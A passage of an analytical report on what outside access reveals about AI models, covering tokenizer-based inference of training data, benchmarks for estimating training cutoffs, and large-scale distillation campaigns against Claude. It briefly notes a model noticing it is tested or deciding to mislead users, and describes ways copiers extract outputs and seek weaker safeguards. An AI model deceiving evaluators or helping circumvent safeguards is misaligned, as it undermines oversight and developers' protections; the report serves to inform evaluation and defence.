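A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every other pair that could have been merged at that step. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in their own samples of each language or type of text, and update the counts after every merge. They then estimate each category's share of the tokenizer's training data with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under many constraints. Some inequalities conflict because their samples differ from the developer's,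 so the program finds the shares that make the total violation as small as possible.

To test this, they trained tokenizers on known random mixtures, 100 for each setting. They also tried a simpler method that looks only at how efficiently the tokenizer encodes each type of text, on the assumption that it encodes familiar text in fewer tokens. An evaluator could measure this from token counts. The errors below, converted from the published averages, are in percentage points:

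| Mixture | With merge order | From encoding efficiency | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 sources, such as books and web pages | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

With ten languages, the average share is only 10%, so an error of 7 points makes the estimate from token counts nearly useless. The reported figures make the merge-order method look more accurate than it is, though, because the researchers' samples came from the same sources as the tokenizers' training text. When they used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on general web text, the typical error for ten languages rose from 0.015 to about 1.7 points. Errors for commercial tokenizers are probably closer to the larger figure, or above it.

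Hayase and colleagues applied the method to published commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% non-English |

Many of the results agree with what the developers had disclosed. The GPT-2 result, for instance, fits OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data to keep only English. The original LLaMA is the exception. Its tokenizer appears to have been trained on a sample that was 23% books, while Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. The Chinese advertising tokens in GPT-4o suggest a similar difference between the tokenizer's data and the model's, so an estimate of the tokenizer's sample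 may be a poor guide to the model's training data.

The method needs the complete merge list in order, which token counts don't provide. In the toy example, "car" is one token whether it came from "ca" and "r" or from "c" and "ar". Well-chosen strings could reveal a little of the order. If "ab", "bc" and "cd" are all tokens but no longer piece is a token, the string "abcd" is three tokens if "bc" merged first and two otherwise. Rebuilding a list of 100,000 or more merges this way would take far more work than checking 17 strings.

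### Testing for a particular dataset

A published tokenizer can also give some indication of whether a particular website was in its training text. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested this with 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites. They trained target tokenizers on a random half of the sites, then tried to infer which sites were in that half.

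Tong and colleagues' most accurate method trains 96 more tokenizers, some on data that includes the site in question and some on data that doesn't. Unusual tokens, such as a name that appears almost only on that site, turn up mainly when the site is included. If the target tokenizer also contains these tokens, its developer probably used the site. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the method scored 0.771, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of unused sites, it correctly flagged about 35% of the used ones. This is useful as a lead but too weak to prove that a developer used a given site. Larger vocabularies revealed more about the training data because they have room for rarer strings.

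Comparing the overall order of merges did no better than guessing in this test. The successful method needs only the vocabulary, so the proposed defence of withholding the merge list would not stop it. Sawada and Goyal's *Train It and Forget It* (2025) showed that a developer could stop using the merge list after training and instead split text by repeatedly taking the longest token that fits. This barely affected performance on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the only model tested. The developer could then publish the vocabulary without the merge list, but would also have to shuffle the token numbers, which normally follow the order of the merges. Doing both would obstruct the method of Hayase and colleagues. Tong and colleagues tested a different defence, removing rare tokens, which weakened their attack but made the tokenizer less efficient and didn't fully protect large datasets.

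### What the secret is worth

Many models have public tokenizers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have all published tokenizers, partly so that customers can predict their bills. An evaluator testing an unreleased model also usually knows which company made it, so matching the model to a family adds little information.

A change of tokenizer is more informative, because developers tend to keep one for years. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4. GPT-4o's new tokenizer encoded non-English text in fewer tokens, which reflected OpenAI's push to serve more languages. An evaluator could have found this before launch by sending the same Hindi or Arabic text to the old and new models and comparing token counts, without seeing a merge list.

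A new tokenizer also suggests that the developer has trained a new base model instead of training the old one further, because changing the vocabulary means retraining at least the input and output layers. This evidence isn't conclusive. The Japanese company Rakuten added thousands of tokens to an existing Mistral model and continued its training. Evaluators also can't tell from token counts whether two versions share most of their weights.

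Customers can detect a tokenizer change as soon as the model is on sale. Anthropic offers an interface that counts tokens for any Claude model, and Willison (2026) used it to build a tool that compares the models' counts. Willison believes Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer, though Claude 3 seems to have done so earlier. An evaluator with pre-launch access would have known about the Opus 4.7 change sooner, but only by the length of the testing period.

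## Finding where a model's training data ends

A new tokenizer may show that a developer has trained a new base model, but not when. The training cutoff gives a better idea of the timing, and an evaluator can find it just by asking ordinary questions about dated events. Asking the model for its cutoff date is quicker, but the answer is often wrong by a year or more.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models for their training cutoffs. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before the one xAI had published. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years too early. One likely reason is that a model trains on text written before it existed, so the language models described in that text are older ones.

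Hidden instructions can also give a model the wrong cutoff date. Users in the forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* found that GPT-5.4 repeats the June 2024 date in OpenAI's built-in instructions. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models generate research ideas, reports that OpenAI's documentation gives August 2025. Matching cutoff dates are also weak evidence that two models come from the same developer. Hunter Alpha, the anonymous model that turned out to be Xiaomi's, gave the same May 2025 cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot when Reuters tested it, according to the report in The Standard.

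### Three dates called "the cutoff"

The stated cutoff is the training data end date that the developer publishes. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of a given source, such as Wikipedia, that best matches what the model learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between these two cutoffs. The latest trace is the date of the newest text anywhere in the training data, which may be months after both.

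Some developers now publish more than one date for a model. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5 lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both in January 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two were five months apart, in February and July 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial knowledge, reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 but says some of the training data was collected as late as 6 August. That is four weeks before Astra's release.

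### Dated versions of the same documents

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs by checking which version of a document a model predicts best. They measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. If a model gave every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. At 0.2 it would be 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

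Researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each. For every month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. As few as 100 pages gave consistent results.

The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from that month. The RedPajama models were trained on data that includes a copy from March 2023, but they best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

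Because the RedPajama data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in it dated from before 2023. Much of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its new editions still contain many old pages and old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The programs developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's creators had deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which outweighed the older versions. The effective cutoff was earlier in models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

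Evaluators with query access can rarely use this method, because it requires the model's probability for every token of a text they supply. Commercial interfaces that still return log probabilities generally do so only for tokens the model writes.

### Questions about dated events

LLMLagBench needs only a model's text responses. Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, and rejected any that a model could answer without reading the news, such as the date of a scheduled holiday. One suitable question is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

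The DeepSeek model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human markers on a sample of 500 questions. To find breaks in the scores over time, an algorithm then put them in date order and split them into segments, placing the cuts where they left the scores closest to their segment's average. Each extra cut added a penalty, so the algorithm made one only when the improvement in fit outweighed it.

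| Model | Model's own answer | Stated cutoff | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
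| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | August 2024 | January 2024 |

The last break is often close to the stated cutoff. Small models are harder to date because they contain less information about every period. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the break comes four months earlier in the smaller one. A small Qwen model declined 87% of the questions and showed no break.

The algorithm found two or more breaks in 22 of the 35 models. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have finished an initial round of training on data up to early 2023, then added a smaller amount of newer text.

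Their results cast doubt on this explanation. Twelve models from nine developers have their first break between 12 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are very unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same fortnight. A shared cause is more plausible, such as the questions becoming harder from that point on or a change in what the web archives contain. The strongest models, including both Grok models, show no break there, which would fit the questions becoming harder.

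Evaluators can check whether the difficulty of the questions changed over time by giving the same questions to older models whose training data predates all the answers. Li and colleagues did this with four older Qwen models. Between the first four months and the last four months of the test period, Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and the older models' accuracy fell by about 4, so harder questions explain little of Astra's decline.

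### Models that decline to answer

A developer may train a model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff, even if the training data contains the answers. Pęzik and colleagues therefore record refusals separately. Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% across its two breaks. Because the rise coincides with the drop in the model's scores, they take it as a sign that the model's knowledge ends there. However, the same pattern would appear if xAI had trained the model to decline questions about later events.

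Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem. FinCutBench has 200 of them for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on topics such as interest-rate decisions and share prices. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On questions from January to September 2026, Astra scored 53.8% when it had to choose. When Li and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as an answer, it chose that answer 96.4% of the time and its score fell to 3.5%. LLMLagBench invites models to say they don't know, so for a model as cautious as Astra, it would probably date the end of the training data much too early.

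### A clear break and a gradual decline

The shape of the decline matters as well as its date. Here are invented results for two models, as the percentage of questions answered correctly about each month's events:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

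An algorithm that looks for a single break puts it between May and June for both models. For Model A, the squared distances from the two segment averages add up to 15, and moving the break one month earlier raises the total to about 4,100. For Model B, the same move raises the total only from 1,360 to about 1,610, so the data are only weak evidence for one month over another.

Model A's results suggest that the developer collected text evenly up to the end of May and then stopped. Model B's results could mean that the developer collected everything around September, when websites had not yet published much about the summer, or that it finished the main dataset in February and added smaller amounts of newer text later. Either way, if the 20% for August is more than lucky guessing, Model B's training data runs about three months later than Model A's, although the algorithm gives both models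 the same date.

Li and colleagues handle gradual declines by fitting a high level, then a straight slope down to a low level. They take the first month at the low level as the cutoff, which is September for Model B. In their results for real models, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined gradually from October 2025 to June 2026.

Tests give different dates partly because they define the cutoff differently. FinCutBench puts the cutoff for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at June 2026, two months after Astra's stated cutoff and four months after Sol's. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) mostly found cutoffs earlier than the stated ones, by up to eight months. Jia repeatedly asks a model what happened in the market after a given date, and takes the cutoff to be the last month for which the model's recall is still above a set threshold.

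Jia's estimate of Haiku 4.5's training cutoff is October 2024, and FinCutBench's is February 2025. When Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on random resamples of the questions, 90% of the dates they obtained for this model fell between July 2024 and April 2025, a range that includes both estimates. The estimates can also depend on sampling settings, as changing the temperature moved one of Jia's cutoffs by four months.

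These tests are cheap. Jia's full set of measurements, which covers more than the cutoff, cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model. LLMLagBench's questions would cost under $2 at GPT-6 Astra's input price if each takes about 80 tokens, but the answers and any reasoning would add to that.

### What the date tells a rival

A model can't learn about an event before it happens. If an unreleased model reliably answers questions about unpredictable events in May, its developer was still adding training data in May or later. Training may have ended much later, since developers can spend months on further training that adds few new facts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat a model's release date as the latest its training data could end. An unreleased model has no such date, so the limit is the day of the test.

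A rival could also use the cutoff date to guess when the model will launch. Claude Fable 5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all came out roughly three to five months after their stated cutoffs. The date adds little if the rival already knows that outside testing has begun, because testing alone suggests a launch is near.

It is harder to tell from the cutoff whether the developer has trained a new base model. An unchanged cutoff suggests an old base model. The last breaks of DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.1 all fall within three weeks of July 2024, and DeepSeek built R1 and V3.1 on V3's base model. But a developer can also train several base models on the same text. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have data up to January 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for four newer models, which are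 unlikely to share one base model because their input prices range from $0.10 to $10 per million tokens.

Different estimated cutoffs are also weak evidence. Alibaba released two Qwen3.5 models eight days apart in February 2026, and FinCutBench estimates that their cutoffs are eight months apart, but the likely range for one includes the estimated date for the other.

A later cutoff could come from a new pretraining run or from continued pretraining, in which the developer trains an existing model further on newer text. A step down in accuracy for recent months, as in Claude Sonnet 4, might point to continued pretraining, but thin coverage of recent events would produce the same pattern. If the developer added enough new text, there might be no step at all. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need other evidence, such as a new tokenizer or an unusual jump in test scores.

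Further training can also leave a model's cutoff unchanged. Pęzik and colleagues compared a Mistral model with a version given continued pretraining. The original attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. The newer version got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which the researchers attributed to lucky guesses and marking errors. An evaluator who counted those answers as knowledge would have placed its cutoff too late.

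A model with search tools can answer questions about last week's news, so its answers may not reveal where its training data ends. Jia warns that several 2026 services turn search on by default. An evaluator should switch it off, and suspect that it is still running if accuracy stays high up to the day of the test. If the developer runs searches that the evaluator can't see, the evaluator can't establish the cutoff from the answers.

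Hidden instructions may contain recent facts as well as dates. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. One correct answer about a late event is therefore weak evidence that the training data extends that far, and an evaluator needs many correct answers on unrelated subjects.

The cutoff date given in a model's instructions can change how much its answers reveal. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, a month after the model's stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the instructions that the model's cutoff was November, it gave the correct day. They caution that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing the visit in October.

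A developer could instruct a model to behave as if its data ended earlier, but this would hide the cutoff only partly. In the forecasting experiments of *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), such instructions closed only 48% of the gap between a model that knew the outcomes and one that didn't. Training the model to decline questions about recent events would defeat a test like LLMLagBench, but multiple-choice questions could still expose what it knows. The developer could remove the evidence by leaving recent text out of the training data, but customers would then get a model with older knowledge.

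## Training a copy on a model's outputs

Query access can reveal a model's width, tokenizer and training cutoff. A tester's saved transcripts also contain the model's answers, and anyone with enough good answers can train another model to imitate them. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The volumes it reports give some idea of how useful the transcripts of an ordinary test would be to a rival.

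### How distillation works

Distillation starts with prompts that call for the skill the copier wants, such as fixing bugs in software. The copier sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves its answers along with any reasoning traces the interface returns. The copier then filters the answers, for example by running the teacher's code and keeping only what works. Finally, the copier fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, which means training it further to predict the saved answers one token at a time. The training reduces this quantity:

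loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

This loss is the logarithm of the student's perplexity on the teacher's answer, and the symbols mean the same as in the perplexity formula. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is about 1.07. If training raises the probabilities to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.32, and the student becomes more likely to write that answer itself.

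In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, not only on the token the teacher produced. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial interfaces don't return enough information for this. An interface that shows 20 log probabilities per token returns some of that information, so an evaluator with that access would have somewhat better training data than one who sees only text.

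The copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to repeat what scored well. The student never sees the teacher's own answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

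The teacher can also write tasks for reinforcement learning. A student learning to program needs many different problems, each with a test that checks the solution automatically. Once it has them, it can train without the teacher, and might even become better at them than the teacher. Anthropic says copiers have tried to generate tens of thousands of such tasks.

An evaluator's transcripts are mainly useful as a source of answers, because evaluators usually bring their own tasks and their own ways of grading.

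### The campaigns of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
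| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision; later, reasoning traces | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools over many steps | Request data, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

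Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also competes with the three companies it accused and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

### Later campaigns and the government response

The February figures now look small next to those in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives totals for five. The observation periods differ, so the last column converts each total to an approximate daily average.

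| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks was 80 times its total for all of February. But not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave those customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

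The US government took up the accusations in July, when officials threatened investigations and sanctions after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of large-scale distillation. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's release in January. At most, the two models could have contributed to later versions of V3.

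The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. It had made the same two arguments in July, when it flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

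A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from American chips in overseas data centres. The rule doesn't address distillation directly, but anyone distilling a model still needs chips to train the copy.

### How many outputs a copy needs

The number of outputs needed to train a copy depends on how good they are and on what the student, the model being trained, already knows. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, fine-tuned open models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 of that model's reasoning traces. These students consistently beat others trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes this to the way its model divides its reasoning into clear steps.

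Training a model on a narrow method may take far fewer samples. *LoRi* (2026) trains models to reason in internal steps without writing them out, and accuracy stopped improving after about 128 samples. That figure is a poor guide to how many samples it takes to copy a general coding assistant, which has to handle many kinds of task.

Reasoning traces can matter more than the number of answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared different training data for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a test of harder competition problems.

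| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much mathematics the student learned. A model that starts below 1% on school problems may fail mostly because it doesn't write out the steps, a habit it learns quickly from traces. On the harder test, training on traces added only 1 to 5 points over training on final answers. Training on summaries of the traces helped the student, but less than training on full traces.

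Anthropic found a smaller difference between full and summarised reasoning in a much stronger student. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% when trained on summarised reasoning. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much of the gain the summaries preserved.

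Transcripts can be useful even when they contain no reasoning and no model is trained on them. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), researchers turned records of a model's work into written advice and added it to the model's instructions. Advice from records without reasoning recovered at least 55% of the performance the model lost when reasoning was off, and in some cases all of it or slightly more. They wrote each set of advice only once, so some of the variation may be chance. They also gave the advice to the same model that had produced the records, GPT-5.4-mini, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would help a weaker one.

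### What passes from teacher to student

Skills seem to transfer more easily than facts, at least when the student learns from feedback on its own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with invented facts stored in random tables, so the student couldn't work them out from a rule. The skill was combining several of these facts in the right order. The student first trained only on simple chains of lookups. Feedback from the teacher then taught it to combine separate branches but didn't teach it new table entries. A likely reason is that a student rarely writes a fact it doesn't know, so the teacher has no correct attempt to reward.

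A student trained on the teacher's own text can learn only the facts that appear in it, which limits what a copier could get from test transcripts. For example, ten thousand attempts at hacking exercises would contain very little of the obscure knowledge that Li used to estimate models' sizes.

Reasoning ability learned from a model's outputs may carry over to subjects those outputs barely cover. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help the student model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic also says the frontier model's safeguards don't transfer to the student. If the finding about abilities holds, a copier could gain some dangerous ability from harmless transcripts about related skills, such as planning a long task or debugging code. Anthropic gives no figures for this finding,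 so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

### How much of rivals' progress it explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI take the strongest position. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development and say DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from other models. Just Security likewise argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

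Lambert thinks the share is overstated. Writing about the February figures, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could noticeably improve a model, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had only about 20 billion tokens. But training on a teacher's outputs can make a student worse, and finding out what works takes research. Most of the computation in large-scale reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a teacher can't supply.

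The later campaigns weaken parts of this argument. Their volumes are far larger, and a teacher that writes the tasks and grades the attempts can help with reinforcement learning even if the student must generate every attempt itself. *Ring-Zero*'s 100,000 samples also suggest that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be of some use, although DeepSeek used some of them for grading and rewording.

The best evidence of dependence on distillation is that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, after access got harder. A single anonymous source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month. The delay suggests that distillation speeds up development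 considerably, but doesn't show that Z.ai couldn't develop models without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the US advisory and Anthropic's figures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole.

### Test transcripts as training data

An evaluator who gives a model 500 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and 30 turns per attempt, would have 300,000 exchanges with it. That is twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February and about a fortieth of the number it attributed to MiniMax. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign would have reached 300,000 in about two and a half hours.

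Counting exchanges makes the test look larger than it is. In a long task, each request usually includes everything that came before. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 465,000 tokens per attempt, but the finished transcript has only 30,000. The whole test would leave 10,000 transcripts with 300 million tokens of distinct text, or 1.5% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Twenty attempts at one task also teach less than single attempts at 20 tasks. (The same correction would shrink the campaigns, by an amount that depends on how much of their traffic was long tasks.)

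Test transcripts are unusually clean training data because the evaluator has already graded every attempt. A copier could keep the successful attempts without having to work out which ones succeeded. If the transcripts include several attempts at the same problem, the copier could also pick the best solution.

The value of test outputs for training a copy depends heavily on what the test measures. Multiple-choice questions about biology produce short answers with little to imitate, and a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests produces many refusals. Long software and hacking tasks produce outputs much closer to what copiers want. Anthropic says Zhipu built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws, then collected a leading American model's solutions to them. An evaluator testing for the same ability would routinely produce similar material.

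Training on 10,000 such transcripts could probably improve a capable student model at a particular kind of task, but it would not be enough to reproduce a leading model's full range of abilities.

The risk also depends on who holds the transcripts. The evaluator, its contractors and the cloud company that hosts its software may each have copies. If the evaluator uses another developer's model to grade the answers, that developer receives the text too. Anthropic reports that intermediaries logged conversations with Claude while passing on users' requests, then supplied them to data vendors, which sold them to SenseTime, another Chinese company.

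A government institute that trains no models has little direct use for the transcripts, but it may belong to a government that funds a national model. A university group or private testing company may train models itself, even if only for research. Formally separating the people who test from the people who train would reduce the risk, as long as the testers don't share transcripts with the trainers through a common archive.

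### Reasoning traces and reduced safeguards

Some evaluators receive raw reasoning traces before release, and these are what copiers have worked hardest to get. According to Anthropic's figures, training a copy on full reasoning instead of summaries raised its score on the software test by 8.6 points. Customers can buy the summaries but not the traces, so the traces would still be more useful to copiers than anything sold after launch.

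Outputs from a reduced-safeguard model are also sensitive because they can include answers that full safeguards would block. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A tester who has Fable 5 without its safeguards would collect the answers that Zhipu couldn't get. Some of them could be dangerous in the hands of anyone who read them, even if nobody trained a model on them.

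Early access temporarily makes a model's outputs more useful to copiers. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows how much copiers want the latest version, and a tester may have that version's outputs weeks before any customer does. But Anthropic says all the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale, and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. None of the reported campaigns involved transcripts from an official test.

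### Defences and their cost to testers

Developers can make distillation harder by showing less of the model's reasoning, for example by giving summaries instead of full traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures had cut copiers' data collection by about 90% to 99%. This is the company's own early estimate, and it can't include campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed. For testers, summaries would be a poor substitute for traces in any test of honesty, because they may leave out the moment when the model noticed it was being tested or decided to mislead the user.

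According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now also returns an error if a customer sends back the model's encrypted reasoning after changing the messages, instructions or tools that came before it. The rule applies to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and, on some earlier models, to accounts opened since 31 August. Testers have good reasons to make such changes, for instance to see whether a model behaves differently when a hint that it is being tested is removed. They can still make them by dropping the earlier reasoning, but the model then continues without it and may use many more tokens. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a second organisation can't fully resume the first one's test.

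Quotas are simpler, but a test can involve as many exchanges as a campaign. A limit of a million exchanges would have stopped Moonshot and MiniMax without affecting the 300,000-exchange test, but a limit low enough to stop DeepSeek's February campaign would have cut the test off halfway. The developer can raise the quota for a known evaluator, but must first know roughly how many exchanges the test will need.

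Searching logs for suspicious patterns creates a similar problem. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills, and capability tests also fit that pattern. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to EconoTimes. At 0.1%, a 30-turn attempt would have a 3% chance of being blocked, so about 300 of the test's 10,000 attempts would be incomplete. The rate could be higher for tests because they resemble distillation more than ordinary use does. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests.

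A developer that reads the logs also learns the evaluator's test questions and could train its next model on them. This is one reason for a European rule on switching off logs. But without logs, the developer has to trust the evaluator not to misuse the access.

Of the defences against copying, secretly changing answers does the most harm to testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. If a developer did this to an evaluator by mistake, the model would look weaker than it is and the evaluator wouldn't know why. Willison records that in June 2026 Anthropic announced silent changes to some of Claude Fable 5's answers, then withdrew the policy after researchers objected. He says the changes applied to questions about speeding up AI research, while Goargula AI News (2026) says they applied to suspected distillation. Goargula also says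 that suspected distillation requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator can exclude those results, but can't measure what Fable would have done.

A contract can forbid the evaluator from training models on transcripts or sharing them. Lambert notes that developers' standard terms have long banned training competing models on their outputs, but that developers have taken no action against smaller model builders. A ban should work better against an evaluator, because the developer knows who it is and can end its access. A ban worded too broadly could also stop the evaluator from training a small model to grade answers or detect deception, which is a legitimate part of testing.

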